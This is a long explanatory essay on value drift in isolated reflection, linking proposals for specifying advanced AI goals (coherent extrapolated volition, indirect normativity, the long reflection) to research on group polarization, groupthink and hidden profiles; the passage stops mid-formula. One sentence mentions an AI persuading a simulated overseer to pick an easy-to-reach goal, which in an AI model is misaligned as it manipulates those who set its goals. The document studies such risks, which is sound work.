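# Value drift in isolated groups and in AI systems that reflect without outside input

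## Reflection without outside input, and what counts as drift

Value drift is a change in values caused by the process of deliberation itself, rather than by reasons the people deliberating would have accepted when they began. A committee that drops an old policy after reading a new study has learned something, but if it talks for a month, reads nothing, and ends up wanting what none of its members wanted at the start, it may have drifted, though it may also have reasoned well. This difference matters in practice because several proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe leave the hardest moral questions to a long period of reflection in isolation.

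Reflection here means revising beliefs or values by reasoning and discussion, without new observation. The process is a closed loop if nothing comes in from outside, so that each state depends only on earlier states. A polar crew in winter or a secluded religious community comes fairly close to this. AI systems can come closer, since an engineer can restrict a program to reading only its own earlier output.

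### Proposals to reflect first and act later

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) against giving a superintelligent AI a list of moral rules. The programmers might have the rules wrong, and the machine would then enforce the mistake permanently. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they hope to be, and had matured for longer together, and to act where those wishes agree.

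In the simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but in a sense he wants B, and a helper who knew the facts would see this. The AI is meant to take the same correction much further, by working out what Fred would want if he knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the person he hopes to be, and had spent a long time with other people. All of this happens inside the AI's model of human minds, which starts from living people and predicts how they would change.

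Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating the person you would become "alone in a padded cell". He also named three quantities for the AI to track. Spread is high when the outcome of the extrapolation is unpredictable or random. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

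Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave a more exact version of the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for specifying a procedure that finds an AI's goal instead of writing down the goal itself. In Christiano's scheme, the procedure is one person thinking. A precise model of a human mind deliberates for as long as it likes in a simulated environment with enormous computing resources, and whatever it finally decides defines the AI's goal. The seclusion is partly deliberate, because an AI that could send messages to the simulated person could persuade that person to choose a goal that is easy to reach.

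Christiano (2012) offered the scheme in *A formalization of indirect normativity* as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* replies that the scheme formalises only how the problem is handed to simulated humans, and leaves the extrapolation to them. That seems right, and it means the outcome depends on what long seclusion does to those simulated humans.

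In the long reflection, humanity would reach a safe and peaceful condition, postpone superintelligent AI and other irreversible steps, and spend centuries or even millennia working out what it values. Ordinary people and their descendants would do the reflecting, so no simulation is needed. The plan idealises their circumstances by removing competition and hurry. Science would continue, so people could still discover surprising facts, but there would be no outsider to notice if humanity's values had gone wrong.

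In a later essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano favours a partial version in which AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate at their own pace. At present, a community with bad habits of reasoning tends to lose ground to communities that reason better. He worries that if a community's resources no longer depend on how well it thinks, it could reach absurd conclusions and then spend vast amounts on them.

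### Why reflection might wander

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, used to assume that humanity would reflect well if it could secure enough time, but he has become more pessimistic. He now thinks moral change often comes from poorly understood and seemingly unstable social dynamics, rather than from philosophers gradually converging on the truth. In his view, people display virtue to gain status and profess opinions they do not hold, and historical accident largely determines which virtue dominates. Dai's father lived through China's Cultural Revolution and told him to watch for the next one. Dai used to think that nothing like it could happen in the West, but he no longer does.

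One reply is that the long-term trend has been steadier than individual episodes suggest. Slavery ended in one country after another, richer societies have tended to become more tolerant, and the Cultural Revolution ended. Dai answers that a society going through such an episode might stop waiting and fix its current values in a superintelligent AI, if it could build one. New technology might also keep an episode from ending. In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano remains unpersuaded and sees little empirical support for the idea that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He separates a rosy view, on which a few groups go wrong and competition weeds them out, from a pessimistic one, on which nearly every group goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. Which view is closer to the truth is partly an empirical question about closed groups.

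Dai has also applied the concern to AI. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" (roughly, what philosophical reasoning is and why it works) before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different objection, which would hold even if nobody in the group ever sought status. It concerns the view that you ought to value whatever an idealised version of you would value. There are many ways to idealise a person, and somebody has to pick one. Giving the person full information does not settle which of two conflicting desires should yield, and people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. The actual person could choose the procedure, but people are torn about procedures too, and can choose badly. Letting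 the idealised person choose is circular. Approval after the fact is also weak evidence that the process was good, because someone brainwashed into a new goal could easily be grateful for it.

Carlsmith thinks reflection can still be useful even if the candidates diverge. Nearly all of them might reject some options, such as a life devoted to eating bricks, and a person can consult them as advisers without treating any one of them as the final authority. Yudkowsky had already allowed that different starting definitions might lead to different attractors, which are states that a repeated process settles into from many starting points, and he accepted this as long as each was a good place to live. He and Carlsmith disagree more about how much authority the result of reflection would have if reflection diverged than about whether it could diverge.

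### Telling drift from learning

A change of values can be an improvement, so calling a change drift requires a standard to judge it by. There are four plausible standards, and each fails in some cases.

One test for drift is to show the result of reflection to the people who began it and ask whether they approve. Yudkowsky considers a similar safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers with a single yes or no. But he asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, yet he expects that even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been wise. By this test, some of the clearest moral progress on record counts as drift. Asking each generation to approve the next small step does not help much, because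 the sequence can still end somewhere the first generation would have hated.

Letting the starting group hear the reasons before it votes is a large improvement. Someone from 1800 who had followed two centuries of argument might come to understand why views changed. This is close to what Yudkowsky calls medium distance, where a wish becomes obvious only after extended education and debate. But an education that long is itself a deliberation, and it can change people's minds by means other than good reasons. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think they have seen something true, while their friends think the book has swayed them without good reason.

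A natural test for corruption, which catches only some cases, is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as when a gifted orator can persuade people of either side of a question. Love of one's home town would fail this test, since a child raised elsewhere would love another town, but few people would call that corruption. The test may also miss corrupting arguments that work because of their content.

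Agreement between independent groups is the standard closest to ordinary scientific practice. If ten groups that never met reach the same conclusion, chance is a poor explanation, but a shared bias could easily be the cause. Ten groups from the same culture may agree because they started with similar assumptions and values, and ten copies of one AI model start with identical ones. Disagreement doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake either, since two careful groups might reasonably weigh liberty against equality differently.

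Agreement with moral truth would settle whether a change in values counts as drift, if such a truth exists and people could consult it. Philosophers dispute whether it exists. If it does, people would have to reach it largely by reflecting, and the reliability of reflection is itself in doubt.

Endorsement after hearing the reasons is the most usable of these, and the definition of value drift is based on it. Researchers can seldom apply it directly, because they cannot bring back a community's founders and discuss the reasons with them at length. But they can often check whether the outcome depends on things that are not reasons, such as who spoke first, how many rounds the discussion ran, or which random numbers a program drew. If changing those things changes the conclusion, the reasons alone did not determine it.

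### Common shift, scatter and narrowing

Such checks test for three signs. Suppose several groups discuss a question on which views can be placed along a line. A group's average position is m(0) at the start and m(T) after a time T.

*Common shift* means that m(T) − m(0) is in the same direction in most of the groups. For example, twenty book clubs that have no contact with each other might spend a winter discussing prison sentences, with no new facts about crime, and all end up wanting longer ones. Group polarization, the tendency of discussion to make a group's existing leaning more extreme, would produce this pattern if all the clubs had started out leaning towards longer sentences.

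*Scatter* is a wide spread of m(T) among copies that had the same m(0) and were otherwise identical. Suppose a programmer makes ten copies of a simulated town council, with identical members and papers. After a simulated year, four of the councils have pledged to leave the river wild and six have voted to dam it.

*Narrowing* is a loss of variety in the views within a group, whether or not the average view changes. Suppose thirty settlers land on an island with a dozen opinions about raising children. Ten years later they all hold the same opinion, and it matches their original average.

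Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. The book clubs may all have found the same good argument, reasonable councils may differ about the river, and the settlers may have learned from experience what works. The signs are grounds for suspicion, to be weighed with what is known about how the change happened.

Scatter and a common shift also need different remedies. Averaging over many runs cancels much of the scatter, as averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, but it does not remove a common shift, because every run has the same bias. A process that happens only once can show neither sign. Engineers could run a simulated deliberation a thousand times and compare the endings, but humanity would get only one long reflection, so narrowing is the only one of the three signs its members could watch for.

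### Closed loops in AI systems

The AI systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to write sentences and whole conversations. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then reinforce the kinds of answer they prefer, which gives the model its manner and any values it has. The tendencies a model has before a discussion begins are its built-in leaning, which statisticians would call its prior.

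A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, and only the text grows during a conversation. The developer, or a business using the model, usually starts that text with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions often hidden from the user. These instructions might assign the model a role or rule out certain topics.

In self-conversation, two copies of one model write to each other without a human, so every message after the opening responds only to earlier ones. In group deliberation, several models, or several copies of one model in different roles, discuss a question and try to agree on an answer. In self-training, developers train a model on outputs that it, or a copy of it, has produced or selected. Deleting the transcript and starting again from the same weights undoes any shift that occurred during a conversation. Self-training changes the weights themselves, so any shift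 carries over into later conversations.

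## How discussion among the like-minded moves opinion

Social psychologists have studied small closed groups for more than sixty years. In a typical experiment, a few people state their opinions on a question, discuss it without any new information, and state their opinions again. If they all leaned the same way beforehand, they usually lean further that way afterward, an effect called group polarization. In politics, "polarization" usually means two camps moving apart, but in the psychologists' sense a single group with no opponents can polarize.

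### From risky shifts to group polarization

The research began with decisions about risk. For his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), James Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option with a moderately good outcome and a risky option with a much better one. For example, the person might have to decide whether to leave a secure job for a new company that could fail. Participants gave their advice alone and then discussed it in groups. Their advice was considerably riskier after the discussion.

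Wallach, Kogan and Bem repeated the experiment with twelve such dilemmas in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962). They asked participants for the lowest probability of success at which they would take each risk, so a lower answer meant more willingness to take risks. Groups accepted lower odds than their members had accepted alone. The members' private answers after the discussion shifted just as much as the group decisions, and the shift was still there two to six weeks later, so people had not merely gone along with the others in public.

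An early explanation for why groups took more risks after discussion was that sharing responsibility makes each member feel freer to gamble. But experimenters kept finding dilemmas on which discussion made people more cautious, which shared responsibility does not explain. As Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) recount in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Myers and Arenson showed in 1972 that discussion pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leans. More than 200 laboratory and field studies have since found the same effect in groups whose members all start with the same inclination.

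The effect also appears in attitudes unrelated to gambling. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they did not. After talking, the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. A general tendency for discussion to make people more positive, or more negative, cannot explain shifts in both directions. A year later, Myers and Bishop found that discussion among people with similar racial attitudes widened the gap between more and less prejudiced groups.

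The best-known political experiment took place in Colorado in 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007) had 63 citizens of mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, only with others from their own city. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. In a 2006 working paper on the experiment, the researchers also reported that discussion increased agreement within the groups.

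The study was small, however. Its sixty-three participants made up only about ten groups, and people who have just talked to each other are not independent observations. No groups mixed the two cities, so the experiment cannot separate the shift caused by talking to like-minded people from the shift caused by talking about politics at all.

*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), a much larger study with over 500 mock juries and more than 3,000 jurors, compared the damages that juries awarded with the amounts their members had favoured beforehand. Juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had favoured. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors instead rated the severity of the punishment on a scale, discussion produced ordinary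 polarization, raising high ratings and lowering low ones.

The dollar result is more troubling for long deliberation because the shift did not depend on which way the jurors leaned. If one side of a question is easier to argue for, separate groups may all move towards it, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. Discussion also made the dollar awards vary more from jury to jury, even as they shifted in the same direction.

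### Argument pools and social comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization. One concerns the arguments that members hear. A person who has thought about a question knows a few of the arguments on either side, and these largely determine where she stands. In discussion, people mostly offer arguments for the view they already hold. If everyone leans the same way, each member hears several new arguments for that side and few against it, and moves further in that direction.

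The other explanation, social comparison, is that people adjust their positions to maintain how they want to appear to others and to themselves. Many people like to think they are somewhat better than average by the standards of their group. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote that to be virtuous "is to be different from the mean", in the right direction and to the right degree. Suppose a woman thinks of herself as unusually generous to the poor, then learns that the other members of her group are just as generous. To stay ahead, she takes a more generous position. If all the members do the same, the group's average position becomes more generous.

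Each process can work without the other. People who read new arguments without learning what the other members think still polarize. So do people who see only the spread of other people's answers.

Researchers disagreed for years about whether social comparison or argument matters more. Sanders and Baron thought that people shift their opinions because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, replied that arguments alone are enough to cause the shift.

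Researchers can test this with groups split evenly between two opposed camps. If people mainly want to stand out among those who share their values, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should grow. If people change their views mainly because of the arguments they hear, the gap should shrink, since each camp hears many arguments that are new to it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap shrank greatly. The usual polarization also occurred but was small by comparison. The camps moved together most on unpopular topics, which fits the argument explanation if people already know most of the arguments on popular ones.

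This is good evidence that arguments matter more when opponents are present. It does not show that social comparison is weak among people who agree, because a member of a split group may not care to impress the other camp. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect.

Brauer and colleagues found a third process that needs no influence from other people. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as health care and the military budget. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, and each had thirty seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue. A fixed schedule ensured that how often a student stated a view on an issue was almost unrelated to how often he or she heard other people's views on it. A student might speak about one issue six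 times and never mention another.

Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A second experiment confirmed this by telling some groups to reuse each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so. The researchers think this happens because people who restate a view pay more attention to whatever fits it and gradually disregard whatever does not. Each statement then makes the next one a little more one-sided, even if nobody has learned anything new.

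### When the shift is reasonable

Becoming more extreme after a discussion can be reasonable. Suppose five people are considering a proposal. Each knows two arguments for it that none of the others know, and all five know the same one argument against it. After they share what they know, each person has ten arguments for the proposal and one against.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose everyone would be undecided without any arguments, each argument in favour doubles the odds that the proposal is good, and each argument against halves them. Alone, each person reaches odds of 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Together, they reach 2^10 ÷ 2, or 512 to 1, about 99.8%. Only the arguments have changed anyone's mind, and this confidence is justified if the ten in favour are independent of each other and the group has a fair sample of the arguments on both sides.

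Now suppose there are really ten good arguments on each side. The five members all read the same magazine, which prints plenty of arguments for proposals of this kind and only one against. A person who knew all twenty arguments would be undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, but the group is at 512 to 1. No member has lied or misjudged an argument. Their mistake is to assume that the 10 to 1 balance reflects the proposal's merits, when it mostly reflects which arguments the magazine prints. To correct for this, they would have to ask how many objections people like themselves would know if there were ten, and allow for the ones they have probably not heard.

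A group that hears the same 10 to 1 balance can go wrong in other ways. If the ten arguments in favour are two arguments in different words, the true balance is still 2 to 1 and nobody's opinion should have moved. Members may also keep quiet about objections that only they know, a failure psychologists study as "hidden profiles". If each of the five had one such objection, the group would know ten arguments in favour and six against, but would hear only one of the six.

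Other people's opinions can be evidence even without their arguments. If five people each reached odds of 2 to 1 from separate evidence, their combined odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If all five relied on the same evidence, the odds remain 2 to 1. Social comparison moves people whether or not the others' evidence is separate. A person who changes position to be a little more devout or radical than the neighbours has gained no reason for the new view, and would presumably have moved the other way in a group with the opposite values.

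The group polarization that experimenters measure is partly learning and partly value drift. Shifts caused by hearing new arguments can be either, depending on how one-sided the group's arguments are. Shifts caused by social comparison or repetition are harder to defend. Members cannot easily tell learning from drift, because they would feel better informed in every case.

### What averaging can and cannot do

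The simplest mathematical models of discussion assume that people move towards each other's opinions. Write x_i(t) for the opinion of member i after t rounds of discussion, on a numerical scale. In the rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each member's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinion:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

The weight w_ij is how much member i trusts member j. No weight is negative, and each member's weights add up to 1. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added a pull towards the opinion the person started with:

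x_i(t+1) = s_i [w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)] + (1 − s_i) x_i(0)

Here s_i is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how open the member is to influence. At s_i = 1 the formula is DeGroot's rule, and at s_i = 0 the member's opinion never changes.

Neither rule can move a group beyond the range of its members' first opinions. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the numbers averaged, so everyone is still inside the range after one round of DeGroot's rule, and likewise after every later round. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule mixes that average with the member's first opinion, which is also inside the range, so its result stays inside too.

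Suppose three people hold opinions at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If each gives all three opinions equal weight, they all move to 7, which narrows the group's range without changing its mean. If each gives half the weight to the person at 8 and a quarter to each of the others, they all move to 7.25. Averaging can therefore shift a group's mean if its more extreme members have more influence, but no choice of weights will move anyone above 8.

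According to the textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, published by Macmillan, some real groups reach decisions more extreme than any member's initial rating. The chapter contrasts this with Muzafer Sherif's 1936 work, in which people judged aloud how far a point of light had moved and converged on middling answers. Sherif's participants did not discuss the light or try to agree about it, and averaging describes their answers fairly well. Averaging can't explain why some groups end up outside their initial range, so something else must move them.

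The two main explanations for why discussion among like-minded people makes their views more extreme imply different things about a long period of isolation. In the first, each member wants to be slightly more extreme than the current average, by an amount d. If the group's mean is m(t), everyone moves to m(t) + d, which becomes the new mean. With a starting mean of 7 and d = 0.2, the group reaches 9 after ten rounds and continues until it reaches the end of the scale or its members decide that they have gone far enough. In the second, members become more extreme because they hear new arguments, so the shift stops once everyone has heard them all, unless someone thinks of more.

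A group's opinion can also shift within the range of its members' views because of how they frame the question. The model in *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) combines this framing with the influence of majorities and the pressure to agree. For example, three friends plan to bet $2, $6 and $10 on a football team, but instead of discussing the size of the bet, they argue about the team's chances, which they estimate at 55%, 70% and 74% respectively. The two friends with the larger bets think they almost agree, so they form a majority, and the third gives in. The group might then bet about $8, above the original average of $6, even though nobody heard a one-sided set of arguments or tried to outdo the others.

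When a group of people or AI agents ends up outside its initial range of opinion, it is therefore a sign that something besides averaging has occurred. The shift can still be justified, as it was when the five people with separate evidence in the earlier example moved from 67% to 97%.

### Discussions with moderators and balanced information

Like-minded groups do not always polarize. In spring 2012, political scientists in Turku, Finland, measured attitudes to immigration in a random sample of adults, on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and divided the rest into a restrictive and a permissive camp. A total of 207 people attended a day of discussion, in five restrictive groups, ten permissive groups and eleven mixed groups with four people from each camp. Everyone received the same factual briefing, which avoided disputed topics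 such as crime. Trained moderators read out rules about respecting other views and giving reasons, and stepped in if anyone dominated or withdrew.

The restrictive people who talked only with each other became more permissive, which is the opposite of polarization. Their average was 5.05 before the discussion, rose by 0.67 during it, and was 6.15 three weeks later. Restrictive people in the mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12, while permissive people in those groups did not change their views. The only sign of polarization was a small shift among permissive people who talked with each other.

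These results are less clear when compared with a control group of 369 people who filled in the surveys but had no discussion. Restrictive members of the control group became more permissive by 0.49 points, and permissive members became less so by 0.51. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measurement to score closer to the average on the next. By the end of the day, the restrictive like-minded groups had moved only about 0.18 points more than the controls. The permissive groups became slightly more permissive while the permissive controls became less so, so discussion may have polarized these groups more than their own scores suggest. The controls did not take the survey three weeks later, so those results cannot be compared in the same way.

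Even so, the restrictive groups clearly failed to polarize, and the experiment offers some clues about why. Among the permissive people in like-minded groups, only those who learned no facts about immigration during the day became more extreme. Personality seems to matter less. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* that the people who polarized and the people who moderated had similar social, cognitive and emotional profiles. The groups were also made up of strangers, and the organisers never told them that everyone in the room leaned the same way, so they had little basis for social comparison. But since every discussion had a moderator and a briefing, the experiment cannot show which of these conditions made the difference.

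James Fishkin's deliberative polls use many of the same safeguards. Sunstein (2005) describes them as having people deliberate on public issues and state their judgments only afterward. Fishkin and his colleagues usually recruit a representative sample and provide balanced briefing papers, moderators and a chance to question experts. In one such poll, America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters met near Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most.

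The voters met in politically mixed groups, so this is weak evidence against group polarization, though it is often cited against the idea that discussion makes people extreme. The argument explanation predicts that the two sides will move closer together in mixed groups, since each hears arguments it did not know. A 2024 study of partisan echo chambers by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley found that discussion among people of one party can widen policy differences and, in some cases, increase hostility to the other side.

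If missing arguments cause much of the shift, supplying them should reduce it, even in a group whose members agree. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, tried this with an AI model in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. Sixteen students in groups of four each took part in two fifteen-minute sessions. In one session, the AI compared the conversation with views from a survey of more than 12,000 people and presented evidence for a view nobody had raised. In the other, it summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

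Most groups became more moderate when the AI supplied missing arguments. When it looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had initially opposed the policy. Four groups are far too few to draw firm conclusions from, and Xia and colleagues present the results as descriptive. The pattern still fits the argument explanation, and it suggests that helping a lopsided group to agree can make it more extreme. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a similar tool in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Students said it raised views they had missed, though one worried that it could become a poor substitute for inviting the people concerned.

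### Which groups are likely to shift

The best-supported condition for polarization is that members lean the same way beforehand. In evenly split groups, members mostly move toward each other. The shift is also more likely if members' arguments are one-sided and go uncorrected, if members know where the others stand and care about their opinion, and if they keep restating the same view. Balanced information probably helps most against one-sided arguments. It would do less to stop members from trying to outdo each other. The Finnish experiment hardly tested that, since strangers who meet for an afternoon have little reason to compete for standing.

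Nearly all of this evidence comes from discussions that lasted minutes or hours, which cannot show how far a group would move in a year. Sunstein (2009) argues that separation from outsiders lets polarization continue, because a group that discredits outside views has nothing to interrupt the process. This is plausible for social comparison and repetition, which do not run out, but less so for the exchange of arguments, which should slow down once everyone has heard what the others know.

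Some plans for long reflection avoid a few of these conditions. Humanity as a whole is not like-minded on most moral questions, so a reflection that kept everyone in contact would start out more like a mixed group than like the Boulder groups. Christiano's scheme, in which a single simulated person deliberates alone, removes social comparison by removing other people. But solitude is not complete protection. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Abraham Tesser in which people who thought about something for longer came to judge it more extremely, with no discussion and no new information.

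## How groups silence doubt and lose information

A group can also go wrong when its members hide their doubts or don't mention important facts they know.

Solomon Asch, a social psychologist, showed in the 1950s how hard it is to contradict a group. In his experiments, a participant had to say which of several lines matched another in length after Asch's assistants had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet people gave the wrong one about a third of the time. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, very few of them told Asch afterward that they had seen the lines as the others seemed to, though many had begun to doubt their own eyesight. Asch concluded that they conformed mainly because they did not want to look different.

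### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

The psychologist Irving Janis described a less conscious kind of conformity in *Groupthink*. People who feel accepted by a close-knit group have little reason to fear punishment for speaking up, but they may value its harmony so much that they stop looking for flaws in its plans, even in private. Janis called this groupthink, a word he meant to sound like the vocabulary of George Orwell's *1984*. He published a later version of the theory as a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982.

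The theory describes a causal chain that starts with the group's condition. Ramon Aldag (2022), in an essay also called *Groupthink*, explains that Janis thought groupthink required cohesion but that cohesion alone was not enough to cause it. Groupthink becomes likely if the group also has little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a favoured option, no orderly procedure for comparing options, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress makes it more likely, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

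These conditions produce eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They pressure anyone who disagrees, censor their own doubts, and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few alternatives, seeks little expert advice, does not re-examine its first choice when it learns of new risks, and makes no plan for failure.

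Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba, hoping to set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. The invasion collapsed within three days. The exiles' commander shouted over the radio that he had nothing left to fight with (Michael Warner, *Lessons Unlearned*, 1998).

President Kennedy had approved the plan after meetings with some of the ablest people in his government. According to Janis, they assumed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan leaked. They also believed a few obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and nobody questioned the CIA about this. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, wrote a memorandum against the plan but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside at a party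 and told him to stop pushing his objections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. When the president asked the members to vote, he did not call on Schlesinger.

Eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs invasion, much the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis, in Janis's view successfully. Kennedy had changed the group's procedures, and Janis took the contrast as evidence that how a group works matters more than who is in it.

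Documents, memoirs and interviews that became available over the next 25 years fit Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs less well. They suggest that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, including possible damage to his reputation, and that the wish to preserve harmony in the group mattered less than Janis thought.

The group also had bad information. The CIA's inspector general found that the agency had no evidence that large numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, and that its officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. The office of the CIA official responsible for the operation disputed these conclusions (National Security Archive, 2026). Drawing on the files and interviews with participants, the historian Piero Gleijeses (1995) instead thinks the CIA and the White House misunderstood each other without realising it.

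Schlesinger's silence is well documented, but a franker group might still have approved the plan, given what the CIA was telling it and what Kennedy stood to lose politically. The administration was also less than three months old, so its members had had little time to develop the kind of loyalty Janis had in mind.

### Which parts of the theory hold up

Past disasters are a poor test of Janis's theory of groupthink, because a researcher who knows how a decision turned out can find warning signs in almost any meeting. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews studies that tried to avoid this problem. In one, Philip Tetlock (1979) analysed public statements by leaders in several of Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and spoke more highly of their own side than leaders in the cases Janis thought successful. Janis would also have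 predicted that they spoke worse of their opponents, but they did not. The study is fairly weak support for the theory, since politicians may simplify in public what they have debated carefully in private.

Tetlock and four colleagues returned to the question in 1992, comparing an ideal picture of groupthink with how groups had worked on ten historical decisions. The wish to agree was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as insulation and a leader who promotes one option, but only weakly to cohesion and stress. Clark McCauley had found something similar in 1989. All eight decisions he examined came from cohesive groups, but he counted only six as groupthink, so cohesion could not explain the difference. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promoted one option, and similarity among the members.

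In 1977 Matie Flowers tested how leadership and cohesion affect group decisions. Groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers, and Flowers trained some leaders to be directive and others to be open. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference, and Flowers suggested dropping cohesion as a critical part of groupthink theory.

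In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones, the reverse of what Janis predicted. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Cohesion may still do harm in large groups that stay together mainly because their members like each other.

Insulation has less experimental support than directive leadership. Esser found only one laboratory study of it, in which insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. Historical evidence supports it more strongly, but Tetlock's 1992 analysis combined insulation with other faults, so it cannot show the effect of insulation alone. This gap matters for proposals to reflect in isolation, because insulation is the only one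 of these conditions that would be created deliberately.

In an experiment published in 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of groupthink theory and found support for two. Seven of the relationships ran significantly in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", which Aldag considers far too generous. Aldag also objects that people often use "groupthink" for whatever happened in a group before a bad decision, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Janis himself wanted to see practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects, before calling something groupthink.

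In 2005, Robert Baron drew a different lesson from the weak results. He argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis supposed, as Rose (2011) reports in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*. If self-censorship and false consensus are common in ordinary groups, an experiment that varies only cohesion might find little effect because the symptoms are present either way. Baron's view seems to fit the evidence better than Janis's. It would also mean that even a calm group with plenty of time and no crisis can fall into groupthink.

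### Facts that only one member knows

A group can lose information even if everyone feels free to speak. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose among imaginary candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the information. When each member had read only a misleading part of it, most groups chose a worse candidate, although together they still had all the facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

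*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with two candidates and three judges. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. The facts are distributed like this:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges know | 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths |
| Each judge alone knows | 2 strengths | 2 weaknesses |
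| Each judge's total | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| The group's total | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Before the discussion, every judge prefers B, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong option. Weighting votes by confidence would not help. To choose correctly, the judges have to tell each other what they know.

Stasser and Titus explained with a simple model why discussion often fails to bring the facts out. Suppose each judge mentions any fact he or she knows with probability p, independently of the others. A fact that n judges know then comes up with probability

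1 − (1 − p)^n

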